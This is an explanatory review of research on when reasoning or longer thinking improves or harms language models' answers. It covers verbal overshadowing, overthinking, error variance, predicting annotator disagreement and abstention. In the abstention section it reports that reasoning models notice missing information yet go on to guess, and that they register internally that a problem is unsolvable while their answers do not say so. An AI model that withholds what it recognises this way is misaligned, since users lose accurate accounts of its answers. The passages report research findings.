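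Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a second version of the task, with 100 problems in which the five faces had different descriptions. If reasoning hurts because words can't capture the differences between similar faces, it should do less harm when the differences are easy to describe. Instead, reasoning cut accuracy from 61% to 32%, a bigger drop than on the original problems. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their finding generalises. The result does show that reasoning made GPT-4o worse at matching faces, but it counts against the explanation borrowed from psychology. The model may simply have been bad at describing pictures.

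### A useless rule and a useful one

In the third task, the model learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes. It guessed each vehicle's class, received feedback on whether the guess was right, and repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds. One feature, such as whether the vehicle suited a cold or a warm climate, predicted the class for about eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so memorising the class that went with each plate would give a perfect score.

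Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually classified every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten because it kept applying the climate rule to the exceptions. People who have to explain their observations make the same mistake. They look for a broad pattern, which slows them down when the exceptions are arbitrary, though it helps when a pattern exists. Reasoning did help GPT-4o in the first round, when it had not yet seen the vehicles and could do no better than apply a general rule.

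Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to focus on the plates and check whether it had seen each one before. In 15 trials, it now succeeded in the second round every time, with or without reasoning. It could therefore reach the right answers by reasoning, but by default it reasoned about the wrong feature. This fits poorly with the idea that some judgments resist any explicit analysis, and better with Wilson and Schooler's explanation that people who analyse their reasons focus on the wrong criteria.

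### Where the human pattern broke down

People who have to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Liu and colleagues asked models whether pairs of statements such as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B" could both hold. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from near chance to 94% on two of the three sets. On the same two sets, it lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at answering directly, by between 4 and 8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those in people because models are trained on a lot of formal logic, whereas the psychologists who ran the original study chose people who lacked training in it.

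The water task is to judge how full a glass must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in another glass. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Models have never held a glass, so they gain no such advantage from skipping verbal reasoning. Reasoning in words did not significantly change the performance of any of the five models, but with only 100 problems the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

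The apartment task comes from unconscious thought research. Liu and colleagues described each of four apartments with 80 statements, and reasoning mostly helped the models choose the best one. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which often failed to give an answer after reasoning. They attribute the difference from people to memory, since a person has to hold the facts in mind while a model can look back at all of them. But that difference may not exist, because the large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues leaves no reliable human effect to carry over. This task therefore shouldn't count as a failure of the analogy between people and models.

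Liu and colleagues also checked whether psychology had led them to unusually bad cases for reasoning. They compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average drop in performance. This supports using psychology to decide where to look for failures. But the evidence is less certain than that figure suggests, because the 50 results come from only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to be similar.

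They accept that the analogy is a way of finding cases, not evidence that models think as people do, and that changing the tasks to suit models may have removed the harm in some of them. For example, an apartment task in which a model had to rely on a limited memory might give a different result.

### Tests on later models

Later studies have mostly borrowed the idea instead of repeating the six tasks. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three experiments with invented languages on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, which was set to low reasoning effort. In one, the models learned a hidden grammar from feedback on 120 strings. Both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate, as Liu and colleagues' results would suggest.

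In a second experiment, on plural endings, however, o3-mini was closer to people than GPT-4o was. The models read short passages in which some invented nouns took the regular ending "-ka" and others took irregular endings, then chose endings for new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 75.6% of the time and GPT-4o 41.7%, compared with 65% for adults in the original study. In the third experiment, on word order, o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including the correct ones, because it accepted only sentences it had already seen. So even within one field of psychology, the reasoning model was sometimes closer to people and sometimes further away.

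*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models infer hidden rules from examples in versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. Reasoning models often did worse than non-reasoning ones. Jin and colleagues trace the errors to breaking the problem into the wrong parts, solving a part wrongly or summarising the result wrongly. Structuring the reasoning better improved accuracy without further training, much as the hint about licence plates did. Both results suggest that the problem is how models reason about hidden patterns by default.

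The most direct challenge to the analogy concerns social stereotypes. People who sincerely reject a stereotype may still associate the groups and traits it links. One explanation is that they absorb these associations from how often words and things occur together, which is also how people are thought to learn a hidden grammar. If reasoning disrupts this kind of learned pattern, it should weaken the associations too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests this prediction with 15 stereotypes.

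They gave models a shuffled list of words, such as words about careers and families, and asked them to pair each with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is

*bias* = (share of career words paired with Ben) + (share of family words paired with Julia) − 1,

so that 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time and 0 means no bias overall. With thinking on, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

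Apsel and Jones then used words with no social meaning. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it about bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" tends to go with good ones. Models linked these words to unpleasant and pleasant ones as people do, and reasoning did not reduce this. If anything, it slightly strengthened the link in the Claude and OpenAI models. So reasoning does not weaken all learned associations. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that the models draw on values from their training, which cover stereotypes but not the word "cause". People who want fair judgments would also not want the stereotype judgments left unanalysed, since the quick answers were the biased ones.

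### A quick answer isn't always an intuition

The case for leaving a judgment unanalysed assumes that the first response has some value that analysis could damage. In people, that response may reflect years of looking at faces or tasting food. In a language model, it may reflect a similar learned pattern, or it may be a default answer that happens to score well on the test.

Kou and colleagues provide an example of the second in their work on how models interpret "some". When they repeated an earlier test on Qwen3-8B, thinking lowered its recognition of the everyday meaning, "some but not all", from 100% to 65.2%. The same test also measures whether a model notices when a speaker cancels that meaning, as in "some of them, in fact all of them", and thinking raised that score from 46.4% to 94.2%. Without thinking, the model gave the everyday reading even where it didn't fit, so the drop from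 100% doesn't by itself show that thinking ruined a sound intuition. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the everyday reading when it thought, so not every model shows this loss.

Thinking can also correct a first reading that is too literal. Tang suggests that this is why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved with deliberation on questions about requests and sarcasm, where the right answer requires looking beyond the wording to the situation. Deliberation helped here even though most people would call understanding sarcasm intuitive.

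Similar behaviour can also come from different processes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the reasoning model R1 on sentences that people find hard to process. Some were "garden path" sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, such as "The old man the boat". Others were comparisons that sound fine but make no sense, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". R1 wrote longer reasoning for these than for ordinary sentences, just as people slow down over them. But even for ordinary comparisons it commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, which is far more working than a person needs to understand a plain sentence. The paper expresses scepticism about any deeper comparison with human thought.

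### What a break would be for a model

The other claim about people, that a break helps, has no direct equivalent in a language model. A model computes only while it reads or writes tokens. If a user waits an hour before replying, the model does nothing in that hour and resumes with the same text. It can't use the break to forget an unhelpful approach, let its mind wander back to the problem or work on the problem unconsciously.

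The nearest equivalent to a break for a model is a fresh start, in which it gets the question again without its earlier reasoning. This imitates one proposed benefit of incubation, losing a mental set, but more thoroughly than any human break, because the model also loses the correct parts of its earlier work. Giving it a summary of the first attempt would keep the useful parts but could also keep the mistaken approach.

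Starting afresh does not by itself make an answer more likely to be right. If the model keeps nothing from the first attempt, the second is another draw from the same set of possible answers, so always discarding the first gains nothing on average. A restart can help only if the model or its user combines several answers, as in parallel sampling, or restarts only when there is some sign that the first attempt has gone wrong.

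Length might be such a sign. Suppose half of a model's attempts finish within 2,000 tokens and are right 60% of the time, while the other half run longer and are right 30% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 45%. A user then decides to stop every attempt that reaches 2,000 tokens and start again, letting the second attempt run to the end. If long attempts happen by chance, the second attempts will be right 45% of the time, and overall accuracy will rise to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%. But if the long attempts come from hard questions that always produce them, the second attempts will also be long and will be right only 30% of the time. Overall accuracy will then stay at 45% despite the extra tokens.

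## Does length cause the errors, or do hard questions cause the length?

How much it helps to restart a long attempt depends on why the attempt is long, and so does the strength of most of the evidence against long thinking. Models write more on questions that are hard for them and also get more of those questions wrong, so long answers would be wrong more often even if length did no harm.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 2,000 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 10,000 tokens each and gets 40 right. Its long answers are 50 percentage points less accurate than its short ones. But if we stopped it at 2,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might well get fewer than 40 right. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both length and accuracy and so makes them correlate.

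A model's longest answers can be wrong far more often than its shorter ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest group, only a few points below its best. The groups contain different problems, so we can't tell from these figures whether R1's long reasoning caused its errors. Difficulty has a large effect on length. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the third of mathematics questions they solved least often as on the third they solved most often.

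Researchers use three designs to remove difficulty from the comparison, and each has its own weakness.

| Design | How it deals with difficulty | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a budget or effort level | The model gets the same questions at every level, and the experimenter sets the length | Small budgets cut answers off, and forced additions produce text the model would not normally write |
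| Compare long and short answers to the same question | Every question contributes to both groups | An answer may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong |
| Force an answer at successive points in one attempt | The question and the line of reasoning stay the same | With many forced answers, some will be right by luck |

Gema and colleagues' controlled condition assigned budgets, and their natural condition compared answers to the same question.

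### Long and short answers to the same question

Hassid and colleagues had four open models answer each question 20 times. For each question, they picked the answer with the shortest thinking, the one with the longest, and one at random. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Mathematics: shortest / random / longest | Science: shortest / random / longest |
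|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% / 47.7% / 28.9% | 69.1% / 65.1% / 57.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% / 55.5% / 37.8% | 64.7% / 62.5% / 57.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% / 68.9% / 56.7% | 64.7% / 63.7% / 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% / 78.2% / 58.9% | 75.8% / 76.2% / 63.1% |

The longest answers were much worse than randomly chosen ones in every case. The shortest were only a little better than randomly chosen ones, except for Nemotron on mathematics, so the problem is mostly with unusually long answers. The comparison leaves out answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the thinking ended, so the result doesn't come from counting unfinished answers as wrong.

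The gap also depends on how hard the question is. On the hardest third of the science questions, right answers were no shorter than wrong ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length made little difference on easy questions or the hardest ones, and mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. Accuracy on those questions was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the model's average correct answer or slightly shorter, and fell when the reasoning was shorter or longer than that.

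These comparisons still don't show that length causes the errors, because an early mistake could cause both the extra length and the wrong answer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that two small models' wrong answers to a mathematics problem were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their right answers to the same problem. If the models tend to keep going when they are stuck, that could produce the gap even if the extra tokens had no effect on the answer.

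A comparison with people suggests that models do have this tendency. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from people and reasoning models that had tried the same puzzles. In the main dataset, of visual puzzles, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, while models' failed attempts were longer. Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

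The evidence is less direct for models than for people because each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. A set of questions about intuitive reasoning showed a similar pattern. A set of questions about relations between things gave mixed results, and each model made only five to eight errors on it.

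Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for the part of a long answer that goes with failure. They collected 16 answers per question from each of ten models and measured how far each answer's length was from the average for its question. Shorter answers were generally more accurate, especially on harder mathematics. The researchers then had another model divide each piece of reasoning into steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts:

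*failed-step fraction* = abandoned steps / all steps.

In all ten models, this fraction predicted errors more consistently than length did. To test whether abandoned attempts cause errors, Feng and colleagues deleted them from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that a mistake still influences what a model writes after it has backtracked. Retrying questions the model got wrong will produce some correct answers even without the deletion, so only a rise beyond that counts as an effect of the deletion. The explanation is still plausible. If it is right, the harm comes from the content of the extra text rather than the amount, and a long answer with no false starts would do no harm.

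### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too heavy has a bias. One that reads 3 kilograms too heavy on some mornings and 3 kilograms too light on others has no bias, but its readings have a high variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide models' errors in the same way:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. If the right answer is 10 and a model answers 13 three times, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9. If it answers 7, 10 and 13, its bias is 0, and its variance and error are both 6. The researchers use "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. For multiple-choice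 questions, they use a version of the formula for probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason for longer, but those questions were also harder. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each science question at their median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter half. They got the same result on software repair tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions.

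Two groups of answers can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. For example, a model might always get one question right and another wrong with short reasoning, but get each right half the time with long reasoning. Its accuracy is 50% either way. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average squared error is also 0.5 either way. Variance makes up none of that error with short reasoning and half of it with long reasoning.

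The similar accuracy does not necessarily contradict the large gaps that Hassid and colleagues found, because they compared the shortest and longest of 20 answers, while a median split puts many moderately long answers in the longer half. Their gaps were also smaller on science questions (8 to 13 points) than on mathematics.

When Hägele and colleagues assigned larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made answers inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased incoherence. More likely, an unusually long answer is a sign that the model was unsure or stuck. Gema and colleagues found a similar difference between natural length and assigned budgets on logic puzzles. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correction, although AI companies don't publish how their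 budgets work.

Harder tasks need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents instead of the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise just because bias shrinks faster than variance. Their prediction also rests mainly on how errors differ between easier and harder questions, not on an effect of giving a model more time.

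### A wider spread of answers

*Does Thinking More always Help?* proposes that extra thinking could first raise accuracy and then lower it just by spreading a model's answers more widely, without improving the reasoning. Suppose the answers fall along a line in a bell curve, and an answer counts as right if it lands in a window 1 unit wide. The table shows how often that happens as the curve's spread (standard deviation) increases.

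| Spread of answers | Answers centre 2 units from the target | Answers centre on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% |

If the answers centre on the wrong place, narrowly spread answers almost always miss the target. A moderate spread lets more of them reach it, but a very wide one scatters most of them far from it. If the answers already centre on the target, any widening lowers accuracy.

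The paper's own version replaces the window with a reward that falls off in a bell curve of width *w* around the target. If the answers centre a distance *d* from the target and have spread σ, then

*average reward* = exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²) / √(2π*s*²), where *s*² = *w*² + σ².

As σ grows, the exponential term rises and the term in front of it shrinks. The average reward is highest when *s* = *d*. When the target is narrow, the best spread is therefore about equal to the distance from the target, which is why a spread of 2 did best in the first column. If *d* is smaller than *w*, extra spread only lowers the average reward.

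The researchers tested the idea on three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by repeatedly adding "Wait" to their reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at about 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. They also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. The entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at about 6,100.

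The experimenters imposed the length on a fixed set of questions, so the fall in accuracy is good evidence that length causes errors. Repeatedly stopping a small model from finishing does make its answers worse, and the rise in entropy fits the proposed mechanism. The early gain of five points fits less well, because it suggests that the first extra tokens corrected some mistakes. The paper calls this gain an illusion that comes from randomness, but a random change to a numerical answer will rarely produce the right number, and a model that already gets 82% right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

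Ordinary thinking also seems to have the opposite effect on the spread of wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and collected eight answers to each problem. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, that chance is

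*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For example, if four answers are wrong and three of them agree, *C* is 6/12, or 0.5. Thinking raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Thinking also reduced the number of problems a model got wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without thinking. The result held in all nine comparisons with enough data.

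He argues that his findings and the entropy results are compatible because turning thinking on concentrates a model's answers, while forcing the model to keep thinking past the point where it would stop scatters them again. If he is right, the spread model applies when an experimenter keeps adding "Wait", but not when a customer turns thinking on.

### Right answers that get lost

Average accuracy can rise even when a model changes some right answers to wrong ones, so some researchers track each question separately. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two models to use between 500 and 16,000 thinking tokens on 60 competition problems. On one problem, a model gave the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. At 8,000, it corrected for supposed double counting and changed its answer to 198.

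The totals in the paper are less convincing than the example. For a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, the researchers count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 problems, a net loss of 18 right answers would cut accuracy by 30 percentage points. But the paper reports that accuracy rose over the same range, from 53.8% to 54.9%. It peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens, then fell by the equivalent of about half a problem. The counts can't be correct as described, so the study is weak evidence on how often models lose right answers.

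Limits on output can also create false cases of overthinking. If a model runs out of tokens before it answers, the experimenter marks it wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models on three sets of mathematics and science questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They counted the questions that a model got right under one limit and wrong under a larger one. Llama 3 8B did this on 25.8% of the science questions, or 19.1% when they excluded runs that the limit had cut off. For Qwen3-32B on school mathematics, the same exclusion reduced the figure from 11.7% to 3.3%, so cut-off runs accounted for most of that model's apparent overthinking on those questions.

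Only one of the four models went wrong on 86% to 94% of the remaining questions, depending on the question set. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that overthinking is real and depends more on the model than on the question.

However, their limit only determined when to cut the output off. They also set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which should produce the same text on every run. A model that finishes its answer within 512 tokens should then give an identical answer under a limit of 4,096. Qwen3 didn't behave this way. The check removed so many of its cases that it must often have finished under a small limit and run out of tokens under a larger one. Unless the prompts mentioned the limit, the most likely cause is small technical differences between runs. Such differences would also tend to affect one model at a time, so the 86% to 94% figure may reflect noise.

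The third design forces answers at points along a single attempt, which avoids differences between runs. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut completed reasoning after each step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They define harmful overthinking as reaching a right answer at any of these steps but ending with a wrong one. On the science questions, Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 55.8% but had it at some point on 77.9%, so it overthought harmfully on 22.1%.

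Luck could account for much of that loss. Each science question has four options, so a model that makes five independent random guesses while reasoning will be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be rarer when a model has to produce its own answer, yet on questions about images, harmful overthinking was more common with such questions (24%) than with multiple choice (11%). But the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. A mathematics competition provides better evidence against luck, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and Qwen3 still lost the right answer on 33.3% of problems.

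Some of the losses are clearly failures of reasoning. In one, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It later changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

A model would gain a lot by stopping at its first right answer, but identifying that answer requires the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that works without the key, stopping the model once its forced answer had stayed the same for several steps. Across the image models, accuracy fell from 66.5% with no early stopping to 64.3% with a five-step wait and 63.2% with a two-step wait. Later reasoning therefore spoiled some answers but corrected more.

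These studies show that thinking can cause errors, but they don't show that length explains most of the errors in long answers. The clearest damage comes from forcing small models to think far past their natural stopping point. Within a model's normal range, false starts probably do some harm, and the model sometimes abandons a right answer. But assigning a larger thinking budget usually raises average accuracy on questions with an answer key, and most exceptions, such as Gema and colleagues' counting questions, come from tasks that researchers designed or chose to mislead models.

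### Questions without an answer key

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and science. Where nobody has an answer key, researchers could still assign budgets or ask the same question repeatedly to measure how often a verdict flips, and use forced answers to find out when it flips. None of these methods would show whether a flip was a correction or a mistake.

Hägele and colleagues gave models open-ended questions about AI safety. They could measure only the variance of the answers, because measuring bias requires a target answer. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart these lists were. The answers varied more on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time to a question about being disconnected. But this compares different questions, and those with longer reasoning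 may simply have been the ones with more than one reasonable answer.

*BiasTrace* (2026) comes closer to a contested judgment by studying socially biased outputs from Qwen3 models. Reasoning that the researchers labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. When they included both the label and the length in one statistical model, each independently predicted a biased output. The researchers didn't assign the lengths, so this is only an association. A prompt that invites a stereotype might produce both long deliberation and a biased answer. Gong and colleagues did assign effort, and their results on simpler social questions were flat. They think those questions, which also had answer keys, were too simple to trigger the failures they saw on long chains of beliefs.

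The influence of abandoned reasoning probably carries over to questions without a right answer, because it doesn't depend on there being one, but the link between length and failure may not. A long attempt at a mathematics problem often means that the model hasn't found the solution, whereas long reasoning about a borderline post may mean that the considerations conflict. That would explain why both people and models took longer to choose between two posts containing the same slur. Variation between runs also isn't necessarily error when people disagree about a post. A model whose verdict varies may represent their views better than one that always sides with the majority, although a user who runs the model once will see only one verdict.

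## Ambiguous questions and human disagreement

A model may reason at length about a borderline post and still answer only "hateful" or "not hateful". The length of its reasoning partly indicates how disputed the question is. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3 reasoned longer on questions where people's answers varied more (a correlation of 0.50). Reasoning length correlated much less with how long people took to answer, at most 0.25 for any model. But most users and programs look only at the answer, so it matters whether the answer also shows that the question is disputed.

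### Predicting how annotators split

Ni and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement. Besides the Gab Hate Corpus, their experiment covered three questions about whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, as well as people's preferences between chatbot responses.

They ran the same three conditions (chat models answering directly, chat models reasoning briefly, and reasoning models) at five model sizes, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They also got probabilities in two ways, for a total of 60 setups. They either asked the model what percentage of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for a percentage predicted disagreement far better, so the results below use that method. Every prompt included the annotators' guidelines and told the model to consider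 why people might disagree.

Let *p* be the share of annotators who say yes and *q* the model's prediction of that share. The variance *p*(1 − *p*) is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues used two measures:

*variance correlation* = correlation between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) across all items

*distance* = average of | *p* − *q* | across all items

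A high correlation means the model is less certain about the items that divide people. A low distance means its predicted shares are close to the true ones. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the true shares for two posts are 40% and 50% and the model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect but the distance is 0.3.

Suppose three of five annotators call a post hateful. One model predicts 60% and another predicts 95%. Both get the majority label right, but the distance from the annotators' split is 0 for the first prediction and 0.35 for the second. The annotators' variance is 0.24, while the variance of a 95% prediction is only 0.0475. If the more certain model also predicts 95% for a post that all five annotators call hateful, its output doesn't distinguish the disputed post from the clear one. A platform that sends posts to a human moderator only when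 the prediction falls between 30% and 70% would not send the disputed post.

On the most disputed items, at least two annotators, making up between a third and a half of the total, rejected the majority label. The reasoning models did better than their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on these items, while results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Brief step-by-step reasoning brought the chat models closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons on the disputed items. The table shows the average distance from the human split on those items when the prompt included no worked examples.

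| What annotators judged | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, brief reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse than brief reasoning on all five datasets, but better than direct answers on four. With worked examples in the prompt, they again did worse than brief reasoning on all five, and also did worse than direct answers on four. So the evidence that long reasoning predicts disagreement less well than brief reasoning is fairly consistent, but whether long reasoning does better than no reasoning depends on the prompt.

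Ni and colleagues also used "Wait" to make the reasoning models think for longer. On the disputed items, using it once brought predictions closer to the human split in 60% of comparisons, and using it twice did so in 57.5%. Neither figure differs significantly from chance, so there is no clear evidence that the extra thinking helped or hurt.

To find out what the reasoning models were doing differently, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, disagreed sharply. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. R1 typically concludes that no annotator would call a post hateful if it contains no slur or profanity. The 85% isn't an estimate of how often R1 reasons this way in general, because the researchers chose only cases where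 the two models disagreed.

### The same model before and after it reasons

Chen and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning, and their results were more favourable to reasoning. Across seven reasoning models and three sets of questions, reasoning brought the answer probabilities closer to the split in human answers in 19 of 21 cases. This comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning, since a model trained always to reason first could do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

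They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On one set of questions, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human split. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in that distance. The written reasoning determines the top answer, while the model's existing tendencies mostly determine how much probability the other answers keep. The text gained most of its influence late, and halfway through it explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that reasoning usually ends by stating a conclusion, which clearly indicates the top answer but gives little information about the alternatives.

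Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, directly varied how much models reasoned when predicting how groups of people had answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. Increasing o4-mini's effort from low to high raised its score from 27.8 to 29.0, while giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4,000 tokens of thinking lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. These changes are so small that they hardly need an explanation, though the researchers suggest that deliberation is too rational to match people's quick choices.

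### Considering several viewpoints

Telling a model to reason through several viewpoints is an obvious remedy, but it can make the model's predictions of human answers worse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested this instruction on four models of up to about 14 billion parameters, which predicted how people in 131 countries answered survey questions. It moved the predictions further from the survey results in three of the four models. For Mistral-7B, the distance rose from 0.322 to 0.391.

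Generating the viewpoints separately worked better. Wu and colleagues listed demographic groups relevant to each question, wrote several perspectives for each group, had the model predict answers from each perspective separately, and averaged the predictions. Mistral-7B's distance fell to 0.287, and the other three models improved more. The method also supplies facts about each country's population, so separating the viewpoints may not explain the whole gain.

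Parallel sampling shows a similar benefit without the demographic information. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B predicted ten times how annotators would rate each item for qualities such as sarcasm or irony. Averaging the ten predictions improved the results on all four datasets. For sarcasm, which annotators rated from 1 to 6, the distance from their ratings fell from 1.00 to 0.91. The researchers also tried a method that works well in mathematics, in which a second model checks each reasoning step and the prediction with the soundest reasoning is kept. The distance was then 1.01, no better than for a single prediction. Always choosing the prediction closest to the annotators' ratings would have given 0.51, so good predictions were available, but checking the steps didn't identify them. An argument about a disputed question can be reasonable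 at every step and still represent only one side.

### Questions that can't be answered as asked

Some questions have no single answer because they leave out something essential. If a school mathematics problem asks how many students on a campus own bicycles but doesn't give the number of students, the right response is to say what is missing. Researchers call this abstention, which covers declining to answer, hedging and asking for clarification. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with missing information, false premises, subjective interpretations or unknown answers. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science.

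In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They gave 126 people mathematics and common-sense questions, half of which were unanswerable, and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both kinds.

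Reasoning models from six families were less accurate than people at abstaining, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Most of the ordinary versions of these models, by contrast, were better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then carried on, sometimes estimating a missing figure, such as the typical number of students on a campus, and calculating from it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answers.

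The comparison with people uses only 24 questions. The task was also easier for people, who saw examples first and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to identify unanswerable questions without being given those options, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

To make models stop sooner, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small ones with the reward

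*reward* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains gets 0.625. If it stops at sentence 5 and abstains, it gets 1. If it guesses after 20 sentences, it gets 0.125.

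They compared this with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also subtracted a penalty for every token beyond a minimum.

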